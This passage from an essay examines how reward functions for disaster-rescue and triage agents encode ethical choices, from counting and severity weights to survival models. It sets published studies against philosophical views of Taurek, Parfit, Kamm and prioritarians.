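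Cardei and Doryab compared the learned policy with several simple rules. Under the nearest-first rule in the table, each responder goes to the closest untagged victim and may take over a victim from a colleague who is further away. Under the critical-first rule, responders do the same but tag all the critical victims before any others. The table gives the average number of steps to tag everyone over 50 runs.

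| Responders, victims | Area | Learned | Nearest first | Critical first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 5 × 5 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| 3, 10 | 5 × 5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 3, 5 | 25 × 15 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| 5, 15 | 25 × 15 | 51.3 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| 5, 50 | 25 × 15 | 148.4 | 84.8 | 103.5 | 159.9 |
| 5, 10 | 50 × 30 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 76.8 |
| 5, 100 | 50 × 30 | 510.0 | 188.3 | 234.9 | 525.9 |
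| 20, 100 | 50 × 30 | 153.7 | 89.0 | 114.2 | 160.1 |

The learned policy clearly beat the rules in the two smallest settings. In the third it led by 0.2 steps, which means little because results varied by four or five steps from run to run. It lost in the other five, and with 5 responders and 100 victims it did barely better than choosing victims at random. The reward probably didn't cause these losses, because the nearest-first rule would almost certainly have earned more points under the same formula. Cardei and Doryab suspect, among other things, that the rough distances left out too much detail in large areas.

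In eight of nine further simulations on a larger area, going to critical victims first was slower than going to the nearest victim first. With 5 responders and 100 victims, it took 375 steps instead of 288. Cardei and Doryab say that the critical-first rule might be best if the measure were lives saved. Their "critical" group includes the dead as well as people who need immediate care, so a version that skipped the dead might do better still.

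The order of tagging matters to the victims only if treatment starts before everyone is tagged. Cardei and Doryab assume that responders tag everyone before the team decides on further steps, so nobody gains from an early tag and finishing quickly is best for all. If ambulance crews instead start work as soon as the first red tag appears, every step a responder spends tagging a nearby person with a sprained wrist delays care for someone who may not have long to live.

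### Counting people carried out

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Decision Support in Multi-Domain Mass Evacuation Operations*, published in a NATO journal, Rempel and Shiell (2023) aim to maximise the number of survivors. In their scenario, an accident strands 2,000 people from a cruise ship on an Arctic shore. A coastguard ship with 50 places arrives after 4 hours and returns every 16 hours, and a helicopter with 10 places arrives after 48 hours and returns every 3 hours. At the start, 1,900 people are unhurt (white), 40 are green, 30 are yellow and 30 are red. Everyone gets worse in the cold. On average, an unhurt person turns green after 120 hours, a green person turns yellow after 48 hours, a yellow person turns red after 8 hours, and a red person dies after an hour and a half. Yellow and red patients need stretchers, which take up three places each.

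The reward for each trip is the number of living people on board, whatever their triage colour. In the model this equals the number of survivors, because everyone left on the shore eventually dies and nobody dies after boarding. The second assumption is optimistic, since a red patient with an hour and a half to live might not survive on a ship whose round trip takes 16 hours.

Rempel and Shiell compared five ways of choosing passengers:

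| Policy | People evacuated, on average |
|---|---|
| Green first, then white, red and yellow | 1,504 |
| Learned policy | 1,434 |
| As many people as possible on each trip | 1,255 |
| Most critical first | 987 |
| Random | 823 |

Taking the most critical patients first, which Rempel and Shiell say people might regard as the most humane policy, saves about 500 fewer people than taking green patients first. The ship can carry 50 people who can sit, or 16 on stretchers. At the model's rates, about 28 of the 30 red patients die before the ship arrives. While it ferries stretchers, people on the shore who could have walked aboard get worse and come to need stretchers too. Green patients board before white ones because they are closer to needing stretchers, which is why the green-first policy also does better than the one that simply fills every trip.

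The learned policy moved towards the same priorities. After a million training runs, it chose people in the white and green triage categories about equally and almost ignored those in more critical condition. By the end of training, after ten million runs, it took more green people and fewer from every other group. It learned to leave the worst injured behind, without being told to, because a person on a stretcher earns 1 point and takes up places that could have earned 3.

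Hospital staff often used a similar order after Hurricane Katrina. Anyone who wants the most people to survive should accept it here too, provided the model is right. Rempel and Shiell call the rates at which people get worse the greatest source of uncertainty in the scenario, and these rates largely determine how much harm a delay does.

### People reached and lives saved

In the two-site example, counting people reached gives South 2 points and North 1. Counting expected lives saved means adding up the gains in survival chances, which gives South 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and North 0.5. South scores higher on both counts, but its score is twice North's on the first and only 20% higher on the second.

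A small change in the medical facts would make the two measures favor different sites. If help raised the chances at South from 0.6 to 0.8 instead of 0.9, a visit there would save only 0.4 lives, and the rescuer would do more good at North. The count of people reached would still favor South, 2 to 1.

A count of everyone alive at the end always ranks the sites in the same order as lives saved. Counting only the survivors whom the agent has reached may seem natural, because those are the people in its log, but it gives a different result. South then earns 1.8 points and North 0.7, because the agent gets credit for people who would have lived anyway. Counting completed treatments creates a similar problem, since an agent could bandage six cuts in the hour that a crushed leg might take and earn six times as much.

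### Should the numbers count?

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denies that the number of people saved matters at all. In his main example, a drug can save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who each need a fifth of it. Taurek argues that if the one person owned the drug, they could permissibly keep it, since none of the five stands to lose more than they do. A different owner could also permissibly give it to the one, for instance out of friendship. Taurek concludes that the numbers alone cannot create a duty to save the five.

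Taurek questions the common view that five deaths are worse than one, because each of the five would lose one life, as the sixth person would, and nobody would lose five. Similarly, he argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine that anyone has. In his view, someone with no special tie to any of the six could show equal concern by tossing a coin, which gives each of them an even chance of being saved.

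Taurek made an exception that bears on rescue services. He imagined the captain of a coastguard ship who can evacuate a large group at one end of a volcanic island or a small group at the other. The ship is a public resource, and the citizens may have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the larger group because this improves everyone's chances. Suppose three people know that two of them will be trapped at one site and one at another, but not who will be where. Saving the larger group gives each a two-thirds chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives each only a half, so all three have reason to prefer the policy. This justification is weaker for a shepherd who lives alone on a hillside and knows that the larger group will always be somewhere else.

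Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He argued that the permission to keep one's own drug is a permission to favour oneself, and that it does not pass to other people. Someone may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, but a bystander who can save either the arm or the life ought to save the life. Parfit also argued that a sum of suffering can make an outcome worse even if no single person feels all of it. He explained why we save more people by writing, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

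Parfit's principle of giving equal weight to each life could describe a counting reward. The principle does not refute Taurek by itself, because Taurek also claims to treat people equally, by giving each person an equal chance of being saved. When the groups differ in size, no policy can give people both equal weight and equal chances. The strongest evidence against Taurek's view is its implication that a captain who can save either one stranger or a thousand may toss a coin, which very few people can accept.

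### The tie-breaking argument

Some philosophers accept Taurek's point that nobody suffers the combined losses of a group, but still think one should save the larger number. Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), try to show this by comparing people one at a time.

Suppose Nora is trapped at one site and Sam and Tess at another, and all three will die unless the rescuer comes. Kamm's argument about outcomes has two premises. The first is that, from an impartial point of view, saving Nora is exactly as good as saving Sam alone. The second is that saving Sam and Tess is better than saving Sam alone, because it is better for Tess and worse for nobody. It follows that saving Sam and Tess is better than saving Nora, and no step adds one person's loss to another's.

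A better outcome might still be unfair to Nora, so we need a further argument that the rescuer should bring it about. Kamm suggests that Nora's claim and Sam's claim balance each other, which leaves Tess's claim to decide the matter. Scanlon argues that Tess could reasonably object to any principle under which Tess's presence makes no difference to the decision. It makes no difference if the rescuer would toss a coin between Nora and Sam, and would still toss a coin after learning that Tess is there too.

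Michael Otsuka, in *Scanlon and the Claims of the Many versus the One* (2000), objects that the argument combines claims after all. Tess's claim alone would only tie with Nora's, so it takes Tess's and Sam's claims together to defeat Nora's. A defender of Taurek can add that a coin toss does not ignore Tess, since it gives Tess the same even chance as the others. Some who find these objections convincing favour a lottery that gives larger groups better odds.

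The argument also assumes that saving Nora and saving Sam are exactly equal in value, but Taurek could deny this and still hold that neither is better. Someone who cannot choose between careers in law and music may still be unable to choose after the law firm offers another hundred dollars a year. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have settled the choice. This objection shows a gap in the argument, though a second life is a far larger addition than a hundred dollars.

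Kamm limits her own argument. Suppose Tess is in no danger and only has a sore throat that the rescuer could cure after saving Sam. The cure makes saving Sam the slightly better outcome, so the reasoning about outcomes would still favour him. Kamm thinks it would be wrong to deprive Nora of an even chance of life to cure a sore throat. A claim should break the tie only if it is serious enough compared with what Nora and Sam stand to lose.

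### What a counting reward rules out

Every counting reward rules out Taurek's view, because it ranks the larger group strictly higher whenever the chosen event would happen to more people there. A trained agent will go to the larger group every time, even if the groups are 51 and 50. The ranking also excludes lotteries between groups of different sizes, whether the odds are even or weighted, so the smaller group has no chance of being chosen. A designer who agrees with Taurek could use such a reward only as a policy that the public has accepted in advance, like the coastguard's.

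The tie-breaking argument and a counting reward agree about Nora, Sam and Tess, whose claims are equal, but they can disagree in the two-site example. Help would raise the survival chance of the person at North more than that of either person at South. If these gains measure the strength of people's claims, nobody at South has a claim that balances the one at North, so there is no tie to break. Someone who always meets the strongest single claim would go to North, although South has the higher count of both people reached and lives saved. A follower of Scanlon could avoid this result by holding that all three have the same claim because each of them may die, but that would ignore how much difference the rescuer can make to each.

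Parfit's position is compatible with counting lives saved, at least if each life counts as a benefit of the same size. It does not support counting people reached or detected when some of them need help far more than others. An agent that counts people reached would help two people with sprained ankles rather than one person who would otherwise die. Parfit would save the life, because he gives each person equal weight but still counts a death as worse than a sprained ankle.

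## Rewards weighted by severity of injury

A designer who wants the worst injured to come first can replace the ones in a counting reward with a weight for each person:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the same 1 or 0 as in a counting reward. The weight wᵢ usually comes from a triage category, so all red-tagged patients have the same weight and all yellow-tagged patients have a smaller one. If red, yellow and green patients have weights of 3, 2 and 1, treating one red patient earns as much as treating three green ones. A counting reward is the special case in which every weight is 1.

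Triage colours only rank patients. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for red, yellow and green preserve that ranking, and so do 100, 10 and 1, but the second set makes an agent pass by up to 99 green patients to reach a red one. A protocol like START does not specify how many lightly injured people one badly injured person outweighs, so the designer has to decide.

### Severity weights in recent systems

In a military drone study, *Reinforcement Learning Based Path Planning for Injury-Aware Mass Casualty Monitoring*, Jensen, Sato and colleagues trained an agent to steer a drone between casualties who need repeated checks. Each patient's priority grows with the time since the last visit, and it grows faster for more severe injuries. It grows fastest for red patients, those with head wounds, amputations or heavy bleeding. When the agent chooses to observe, the drone pauses, the timers of the patients in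 range restart, and the agent earns a reward that depends on which patients they are, with nothing for the dead. In tests with a real drone and printed tags in place of casualties, the agent visited nearby tags in sequence, favoured severe injuries and never went back to anyone who had died.

Priorities that grow between visits protect patients with light injuries from permanent neglect. If red priority grows by 3 points a minute and green by 1, a green patient last seen ten minutes ago is worth 10 points, while a red patient seen two minutes ago is worth 6. If growth is linear and rewards are not discounted, a red patient yields 30 points over ten minutes whether the agent visits once at the end or every minute, so frequent checks earn nothing extra. If the growth accelerates, the agent earns more by waiting longer between visits. A designer who wants frequent checks could instead subtract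 every patient's current priority from the reward at each step, so that long gaps reduce the agent's total reward.

Extra visits for some patients mean fewer for others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Enabled Persistent Surveillance with Energy-Aware UAV-UGV Systems* (2025) gave places in a disaster area weights of 1.5, 1 or 0.5. The longest gap between visits became shorter at high-priority places and much longer at low-priority ones.

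Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, trained five simulated drones to supply up to 50 patients, weighted 1 if stable, 2 if urgent and 3 if critical. The main reward for a delivery is 10 points times the patient's weight, times the steps left on the patient's clock divided by 300. With 150 steps left, this gives 15 points for a critical patient and 5 for a stable one. But every delivery also adds a flat 12 points, and a term for overall progress typically adds 6 for a critical patient and 2 for a stable one. The totals are 33 and 19, so delivering to a critical patient earns about 1.7 times as much as delivering to a stable one, although the critical patient's weight is three times as large. The penalty when a patient's clock runs out is 45 points if the patient was first classed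 as critical and 30 if stable.

In 100 test runs, the drones reached critical patients after 70 steps on average, urgent patients after 79 and stable patients after 93. By the end of training, they served more than nine in ten patients in every class, so the weights mostly affected how long each class waited.

Liu, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents*, built an agent that assigns casualties to hospitals. The agent earns up to 600 points for a critical patient, 400 for a severe one and 200 for a minor one, depending on how quickly the patient arrives and whether the hospital has the right equipment. It loses 600 points if a critical patient dies before assignment and 400 if a severe patient does. Thirty surgeons and trainees took part in simulations with 60 patients, and they lost 6.4% of patients on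 their own and 2.9% when they could ask the agent for advice.

Two military systems use flatter weights. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (Chapman, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that computes an evacuation plan directly instead of learning one. Each evacuated casualty adds 1 point plus a severity score between 0 and 1, minus the trip time. Ignoring trip time, evacuating any two people scores more than evacuating any one. *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (Fischer, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2025) describes a training game for US Army medical planners. An urgent patient's score starts at 10 and a less urgent "priority" patient's at 8, and both fall as evacuation takes longer. If an urgent patient dies, that patient's score becomes −10.

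### People whom help cannot save

START gives black-tagged patients lower priority than red-tagged ones, which a weight that only rises with severity cannot reproduce. Suppose a third site holds one person whose chance of survival is 0.01 without help and 0.02 with it. If this person has a weight of 5 and the reward is for reaching people, the rescuer goes there before helping any red or yellow patient with a smaller weight, even though a hundred such visits would save only one additional life on average.

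The drones of Calyam and colleagues have this problem. Each patient's modelled chance of survival falls along an S-shaped curve. The weight reaches 3 when the chance drops below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and stays at 3 however low the chance falls. Critical patients wait 70 steps on average, and by then even the slowest decline the model allows for them has reduced their chance to about 1%. The simulation still counts the delivery as a success, because simulated patients die only when a separate 220-step clock runs out. The drones cannot observe the curve, so they could not learn to go to patients they might still save.

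Jensen and colleagues avoid the most obvious waste by giving the dead no priority, although someone who is certain to die soon would still be classed as red. Liu and colleagues partly remedy this with an unusual penalty for their hospital agent. If a patient dies after assignment, the agent loses 300 points if it chose a top-level trauma centre but only 100 if it chose a hospital of the lowest level, however severe the patient's injuries were. The penalty therefore favours keeping patients who are expected to die out of the best hospital, which leaves the place for someone else.

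A designer can also give black-tagged patients a weight of zero, but then a small error in the estimated chance of survival can move someone from the highest weight to none. The designer can avoid this sudden drop by multiplying the severity weight by the expected benefit, which is the increase in the person's chance of survival. The agent then earns 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 points for helping the person at the third site.

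### The cost of a wrong category

Rewards weighted by triage category depend on patients being categorised correctly. A patient can be put in a category that is too low (under-triage) or too high (over-triage), and designers usually penalise under-triage more. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to predict how urgent emergency patients are, and multiplies the size of each error, in levels, by a penalty. The penalty is larger for under-triage because it can delay urgent care, while over-triage mainly uses up resources.

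The ratio of the two penalties determines how sure the program must be before it treats a patient as an ordinary case. Suppose there are only two levels and p is the probability that a patient is urgent. Choosing "urgent" has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × λ_over, and choosing "not urgent" has one of p × λ_under. The program does best to choose "urgent" whenever

p > λ_over / (λ_over + λ_under)

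If under-triage is penalized four times as heavily as over-triage, this threshold is 0.2, and the program will raise up to four false alarms to avoid missing one emergency. *Intelligent vulnerability assessment system for college students mental health* uses the same asymmetry in the reward for a reinforcement learning agent, and also penalizes the agent for each case it escalates.

In some scoring formulas, this exchange rate is implicit. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) scores triage programs by 0.85 times their overall accuracy plus 0.15 times the share of emergencies they recognise. The relative penalty for missing an emergency therefore depends on how common emergencies are in the test cases. If 10% of the cases are emergencies, missing one lowers the score about 2.8 times as much as any other mistake. If only 1% are, it lowers the score almost 19 times as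 much.

A system that misses few emergencies may raise many false alarms. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. This is a reasonable trade-off in a clinic with spare beds. After an earthquake, however, a yellow patient mistakenly tagged red may take the only place on a helicopter, leaving a red patient behind. In that setting, the penalty for over-triage should include the harm to the red patient.

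In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Site-of-Care Triage in a Sepsis Simulator*, Ozoemelam, Lau and Dong penalise over-triage more heavily than under-triage. Their agent decides where to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It loses 200 points for each level of care it moves a patient up unnecessarily, and 100 for each level it fails to move a severely ill patient up. But it loses 10,000 points for a death, as many as for 50 unnecessary one-level moves, so sending patients to intensive care as a precaution may still be its best choice. None of the four alternative rewards they tried reduced both deaths and unnecessary intensive care. They suspect the cause is the simulator, which models the illness using intensive-care records.

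### Break-even weights

In the two-site example, let each person at South have a weight of 1 and the person at North a weight of w. If the reward is for reaching people, a visit to North is worth w points and a visit to South is worth 2, so the agent goes to North when w is above 2. If the reward is for expected survivors, a visit adds 0.5w at North and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 at South, so the agent goes to North when w is above 1.2.

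If the reward has no other terms, a weight between 1.2 and 2 sends the rescuer South when it multiplies the number of people reached, and North when it multiplies expected survivors. Published weights often fall in this range. The most urgent category outweighs the next by 3 to 2 in the drone system of Calyam and colleagues, by 600 to 400 in the hospital agent of Liu and colleagues, and by 10 to 8 in the army game of Fischer and colleagues.

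### Larger benefit or stronger claim

The first version of this example with severity weights gave a weight of 3 to reaching the person at North. This could mean that help does three times as much good there, and a utilitarian could then accept the weight as a shortcut for estimating benefits. It could also mean that the same benefit matters three times as much when it goes to someone so badly off, as a prioritarian might hold.

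Based on the survival chances, reaching the person at North does 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 times as much good as reaching one person at South. If the reward is for reaching people, the utilitarian weight is therefore 1.67, which is too low to send the rescuer to North. A weight of 3 is 1.8 times as large, and the difference has to come from priority to the worse off or from a mistake. If the reward already multiplies the weight by expected benefit, the utilitarian weight is 1, and a designer who raises it because badly injured people gain more is counting the same benefit twice.

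The two readings give different weights when two people would benefit equally. If help would raise Ida's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.4 and Jon's from 0.6 to 0.9, both gain 0.3. The weight should then be the same for both if it stands for benefit, but higher for Ida if it stands for the strength of a person's claim.

The two considerations can also conflict. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, assigns numbers to an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a city, where its disabled second child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where its healthy first child would flourish. The first child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the second child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian chooses the suburb, because the better-off child would gain 5 there and the worse-off child would lose only 1.

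A prioritarian could choose either the city or the suburb. Summing the square roots of well-being favours the suburb, which scores √25 + √9 = 8 against the city's √20 + √10 = 7.63. Summing −1 divided by well-being gives more priority to the worse off and narrowly favours the city, by −0.150 to −0.151. Prioritarianism requires some extra weight for the second child but doesn't specify how much, just as START doesn't specify how far red should outweigh yellow.

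### Square roots of survival chances

Prioritarians can derive the weights in the two-site example from a formula if they treat each person's chance of survival as that person's level of well-being. A visit to North then adds

√0.7 − √0.2 = 0.39

and a visit to South adds

2 × (√0.9 − √0.6) = 0.35

North scores higher, although South has the larger gain in expected survivors. The square root gives extra value to a rise from a low starting point, and here that extra value is just enough to outweigh the second person at South.

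This calculation is ex ante because it applies the square root to chances. An ex post prioritarian applies it to outcomes. If the only outcomes are life, worth 1, and death, worth 0, the square root changes nothing, since √1 = 1 and √0 = 0. The expected total is then the expected number of survivors, so the rescuer goes to South.

No other function would help, because every survivor adds the same amount, which is the difference between the values the function gives to life and death. The best policy is therefore always the one that saves the most lives on average. A survivor whose chance of survival was only 0.2 before the rescue ends up exactly as well off as any other.

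Ex post prioritarianism gives different results from counting lives when survivors differ in well-being. Suppose the person at North would survive with a lasting disability and a well-being of 49 out of 100, while the people at South would recover fully. A utilitarian would value saving the person at North at 49% of saving one person at South. An ex post prioritarian who takes the square root of well-being would value it at 70%, because √49 is 7 and √100 is 10. Neither gives the person at North a weight above 1. Justifying a severity weight as priority for people in danger of death therefore requires the ex ante view, or some other reason to care about their chances as well as their outcomes.

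### One patient or several

Parfit called prioritarianism the Priority View. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that the view misses a difference between choices that affect one person and choices between the interests of different people.

Suppose Mia is equally likely to develop a severe condition, with a well-being of 16, or a slight one, with a well-being of 64. She has to take one of two drugs before anyone knows which it will be. Drug A helps only with the severe condition, raising 16 to 36. Drug B helps only with the slight one, raising 64 to 84. Both give Mia an expected well-being of 50, so a doctor who thinks only of her interests has no reason to prefer either. An ex post prioritarian who averages the square roots of the possible well-being levels prefers A, by 7 to about 6.6, and would still prefer it if B raised 64 to 99.

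Suppose instead that one patient has the severe condition, another has the slight one, and the doctor can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the doctor now has a reason to help the worse-off patient, because two people have competing claims. The prioritarian formula favours treating the severe condition for the same reason in both cases, so it does not explain why adding a second person matters.

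Prioritarians can insist that a benefit matters more if it comes when Mia would be badly off, even though nobody else is involved. Or they can concede that the doctor may choose either drug, and argue that prioritarianism is about how good outcomes are, while what the doctor should do also depends on other things, such as what Mia would want. In defending the view, Parfit considered what prioritarians should say when the effects of an act are uncertain, and whether actual or expected benefits matter more.

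An ex ante prioritarian avoids the objection in Mia's case because both drugs give her an expected well-being of 50, so the square roots are equal. When two patients' conditions are known, the same formula favours the worse-off one. The conditions are known in the square-root calculation for North and South, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve's example does not count against it. However, Harsanyi's theorem showed that an ex ante prioritarian must give up the ranking by expected moral value that a standard reinforcement learning agent uses.

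*The priority view* (2018), which defends that view against Otsuka and Voorhoeve, stresses that worse-off people matter because they are worse off than they could have been, regardless of how others fare. This suits a reward made of separate terms, since the designer can compute each patient's weight from that patient's condition alone. On a competing-claims view, a patient's weight also depends on who else needs help and how badly off they are, which fixed weights for red, yellow and green patients cannot express.

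*A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) shows that prioritarianism can recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and worsens everyone's prospects. For example, suppose a rescue agent's reward is the sum of the square roots of each person's well-being. Under one plan, two people both end up at 100 or both at 0, with equal probability. Under another, one ends up at 64 and the other at 25, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The second plan is more unequal and lowers each person's expected well-being from 50 to 44.5, but it scores 8 + 5 = 13, while the first scores 10 on average. The agent would therefore choose the second plan even if both people asked it not to. Prioritarians can reply that the first plan risks a far worse outcome, in which both people end up at 0.

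Egalitarianism also has difficulties. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off*, discusses a case of Otsuka's in which prioritarianism supports the intuitive judgement but egalitarianism seems unable to.

### How many minor injuries outweigh a death

Enough small benefits can outweigh any finite prioritarian weight, however large. If preventing a death earns 100 points and treating a sprained ankle earns 1, then treating 101 sprained ankles scores higher than preventing one death. In the hospital reward of Liu and colleagues, a critical patient's death scores −600 and the best outcome for that patient scores 600, a difference of 1,200 points. Moving a minor patient from the worst placement to the best gains 200 points, so seven such moves would outweigh the critical patient's life.

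Utilitarians accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a death, though they may disagree about how many it takes. Under theories of limited aggregation, weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is serious enough in comparison with it. Several people who would each lose a leg might then outweigh one who would die, but no number of people with sprained ankles could. Kamm's view that a sore throat cannot break a tie between two lives is an example of this approach.

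A single reward function has trouble expressing this theory. Suppose that enough lost legs outweigh one death, enough broken wrists outweigh those legs, and enough sprained ankles outweigh those wrists, because each injury is close enough in seriousness to the next. If the reward respects all three judgements, the sprained ankles must score higher than the death. But the theory also ranks the death above any number of sprained ankles, so no set of numbers can fit all four judgements.

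Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that the strongest claim in a given choice determines which others count. When a life is at stake, sprained ankles don't count, even if they would count against broken wrists. This removes the circle, but the score for treating an ankle now depends on who else needs help. A designer could add a step that removes minor claims whenever a life is at stake, and have the agent count the rest.

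A cruder method is to make the weight for a life larger than the number of people who could be present. In a disaster with at most 500 casualties, a weight of 501 ensures that sprained ankles, at one point each, never outweigh a life that the rescuer is certain to save. The guarantee fails when the rescue is uncertain, because a 1% chance of saving a life is worth 5.01 points, less than treating six sprained ankles. Some people will find this acceptable, since rescuers who pursued every tiny chance of saving a life would never treat anyone else.

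A strict priority order, in which lower categories count only to break ties, removes the trade-off but can work badly even for the people it favours. Calyam and colleagues used a more realistic flight simulator to test a rule that sent drones first to the patients with the highest triage weight. It served 17% of patients, while a rule that sent drones to the nearest patient first served 64% and the trained agent served 70%. Even when the researchers weighted each delivery by severity, the strict rule achieved 19% of the possible total, compared with 64% for the nearest-first rule.

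## Rewards based on predicted benefit and damage

The reward can come from a model that experts in the field already use, such as a curve that gives a patient's chance of survival after a certain delay, instead of from severity weights chosen by the designer. Rigley and colleagues call this approach modelled ethics. Their agent earns a fixed number of points for reaching its destination, and in every other state its reward is the model's output for that state. They argue that specialists such as ecologists already use models to make decisions with moral stakes, so a machine that makes the same decisions should learn from those models rather than from a programmer's intuitions.

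Intuitions are also hard to fit on a scale. In *Hand-set reward function values*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2024) asked 13 computer scientists and engineers to score a drone's delays in delivering life-saving medicine, using an 11-point scale from −50 to +50. A participant who gave −10 to a fairly harmless delay could rate a delay with a high risk of brain damage as at most five times as bad.

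### Hand-set rewards against models

Rigley and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks for a simulated drone. Each task had five maps, all 20-by-20 grids with random start and end points. One programmer wrote a reward for each task by hand and adjusted the numbers after looking at how the trained agent behaved, producing five versions of each. A sixth reward for each task came from a model. The three tasks, five maps and six rewards made 90 experiments.

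| Task | Hand-set reward | Modelled reward | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid in a disaster area | Points for crossing hotspots | Predicted damage | Better than the hand-set average on 4 of 5 maps for total damage relieved, and on 3 of 5 for damage relieved per square |
| Cross a game reserve | Penalty for scaring animals away | Disturbance in a predator–prey model | No disturbance on any map, unlike the hand-set rewards |
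| Deliver a defibrillator | Penalty for delay | Survival curve | Equal to the best hand-set reward |

In the disaster task, each map had five randomly placed hotspots, squares with a higher GDP and population than the rest. The best hand-set reward gave 10 points for a hotspot, 100 for reaching the end and −1 for any other square. On some maps, this reward led to more damage relief than the model did.

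This is surprising, because Rigley and colleagues measured the damage relieved with the same formula that produced the modelled reward. One possible cause is an adjustment they made to the formula. Without it, the drone would have been rewarded for circling over the neediest squares forever, so they subtracted the highest value on the map from every square's value, which made all the rewards zero or negative. If the highest value is 100, a route across two squares worth 80 each scores −40, while a route across four squares worth 85 each scores −60. The drone would therefore take the first route, although the second relieves 340 units of damage instead of 160.

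The comparison with the hand-set average also makes the model look better than it should, since the average includes early attempts that a designer would throw away. The study better supports another of its conclusions, that the results of hand-set rewards depend heavily on the numbers the programmer picks. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends making this kind of sensitivity a main subject of analysis. It argues that if small changes to a reward lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than a winner.

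### Multiplying lives by money

The disaster reward uses three equations from Song and Park (2019), in *Development of Damage Prediction Formula for Natural Disasters Considering Economic Indicators*, who fitted them to average yearly losses in 187 countries. As Rigley and colleagues give them, with rounded numbers, they are:

Deaths = 975.8 − 0.4389g + 0.0004a + 0.0702p

People affected = 205,645 − 96.73g + 0.0954a + 18.02p

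Damage cost = 17,968 + 476.6g + 0.0425a + 0.2442p

Here g is GDP in billions of dollars, a is area in square kilometres, p is population in thousands, and the cost is in thousands of dollars. Rigley and colleagues multiply the three predictions to estimate a square's need for aid. All squares have the same area, so only GDP and population make a difference.

Haiti and Belgium have similar areas and populations but very different GDPs. The table shows the equations' results for both countries, along with the losses in Song and Park's data.

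| | Haiti | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 11.1 million | 11.5 million |
| GDP | $7.9 billion | $462.7 billion |
| Predicted deaths | 1,764 | 1,592 |
| Predicted people affected | 408,000 | 371,000 |
| Predicted damage cost | $26 million | $243 million |
| Product of the three, with Haiti as 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| Recorded deaths per year | 2,293 | 24 |
| Recorded damage cost per year | $105 million | $20 million |

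The equations predict more deaths and more people affected in Haiti, but Belgium scores almost eight times as high because it has more property to lose. In the records, Haiti has suffered far more on all three measures.

Rigley and colleagues assume that deaths, people affected and costs are equally important. Their score multiplies the three, so doubling the cost raises it as much as doubling the deaths. The amount each death adds to the score therefore depends on the money at stake. One more predicted death adds 8.6 times as much to Belgium's score as to Haiti's, and deaths would add nothing in a place with no predicted property damage.

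### Negative deaths

The signs in these equations differ from those in Song and Park's regression tables, where the constants for deaths and people affected are negative, as are the effects of area and population on cost. With Rigley and colleagues' signs, all three predictions are positive for every country in the data. But the constants are so large that the equations predict about 976 deaths a year on an uninhabited piece of land. This matters if the squares on a map are much smaller than countries.

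With the signs from the regression tables, the predicted number of deaths is negative for more than half of the 187 countries. The predictions for Haiti are −210 deaths and about −8,800 people affected, and those for Belgium are −384 and −46,000. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so both countries get positive scores, and Belgium's is more than 100 times Haiti's. Adding people to a small country lowers its score because it brings both predictions closer to zero. If GDP and area are negligible, an empty place scores about 33 times as much as one with 10 million inhabitants. At 12 million, only the predicted number of deaths is still negative, so the product is negative and the place ranks below the empty one.

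### Whether the disaster reward is utilitarian

Rigley and colleagues present the disaster reward as utilitarian and say that the drone should choose the places that would benefit most from aid. But the formula predicts how much damage a disaster does, not how much of that damage aid would prevent. For example, a drone carrying water purification tablets can do little for people whose houses have collapsed on them, no matter how many there are.

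A utilitarian values money only for its effect on people's well-being. Losing $1,000 usually hurts a poor family more than a rich one, so a utilitarian would tend to give a dollar of damage more weight in Haiti than in Belgium. The formula gives a dollar the same weight in both countries, and Belgium's greater wealth then increases the weight of each death there.

Unlike a utilitarian total, the product also depends on how the map is divided. Suppose a designer splits a disaster area into two squares, each with half the deaths, half the people affected and half the costs. Each square's product is then an eighth of the original, and the two add up to only a quarter of it, so the same victims get less weight on a finer map.

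Property damage might still belong in a utilitarian reward as a stand-in for lost homes, clinics and jobs, but the designer would have to set a price on a life to add the two. If we ignore the number of people affected, Haiti comes first in the predictions above whenever that price is more than about $1.3 million. Multiplication avoids choosing a price, which may be part of its appeal, but it still trades lives for money at a rate that changes from place to place.

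### Survival curves

The defibrillator task uses a much simpler model. If t is the time in minutes until a patient in cardiac arrest receives a shock,

chance of survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

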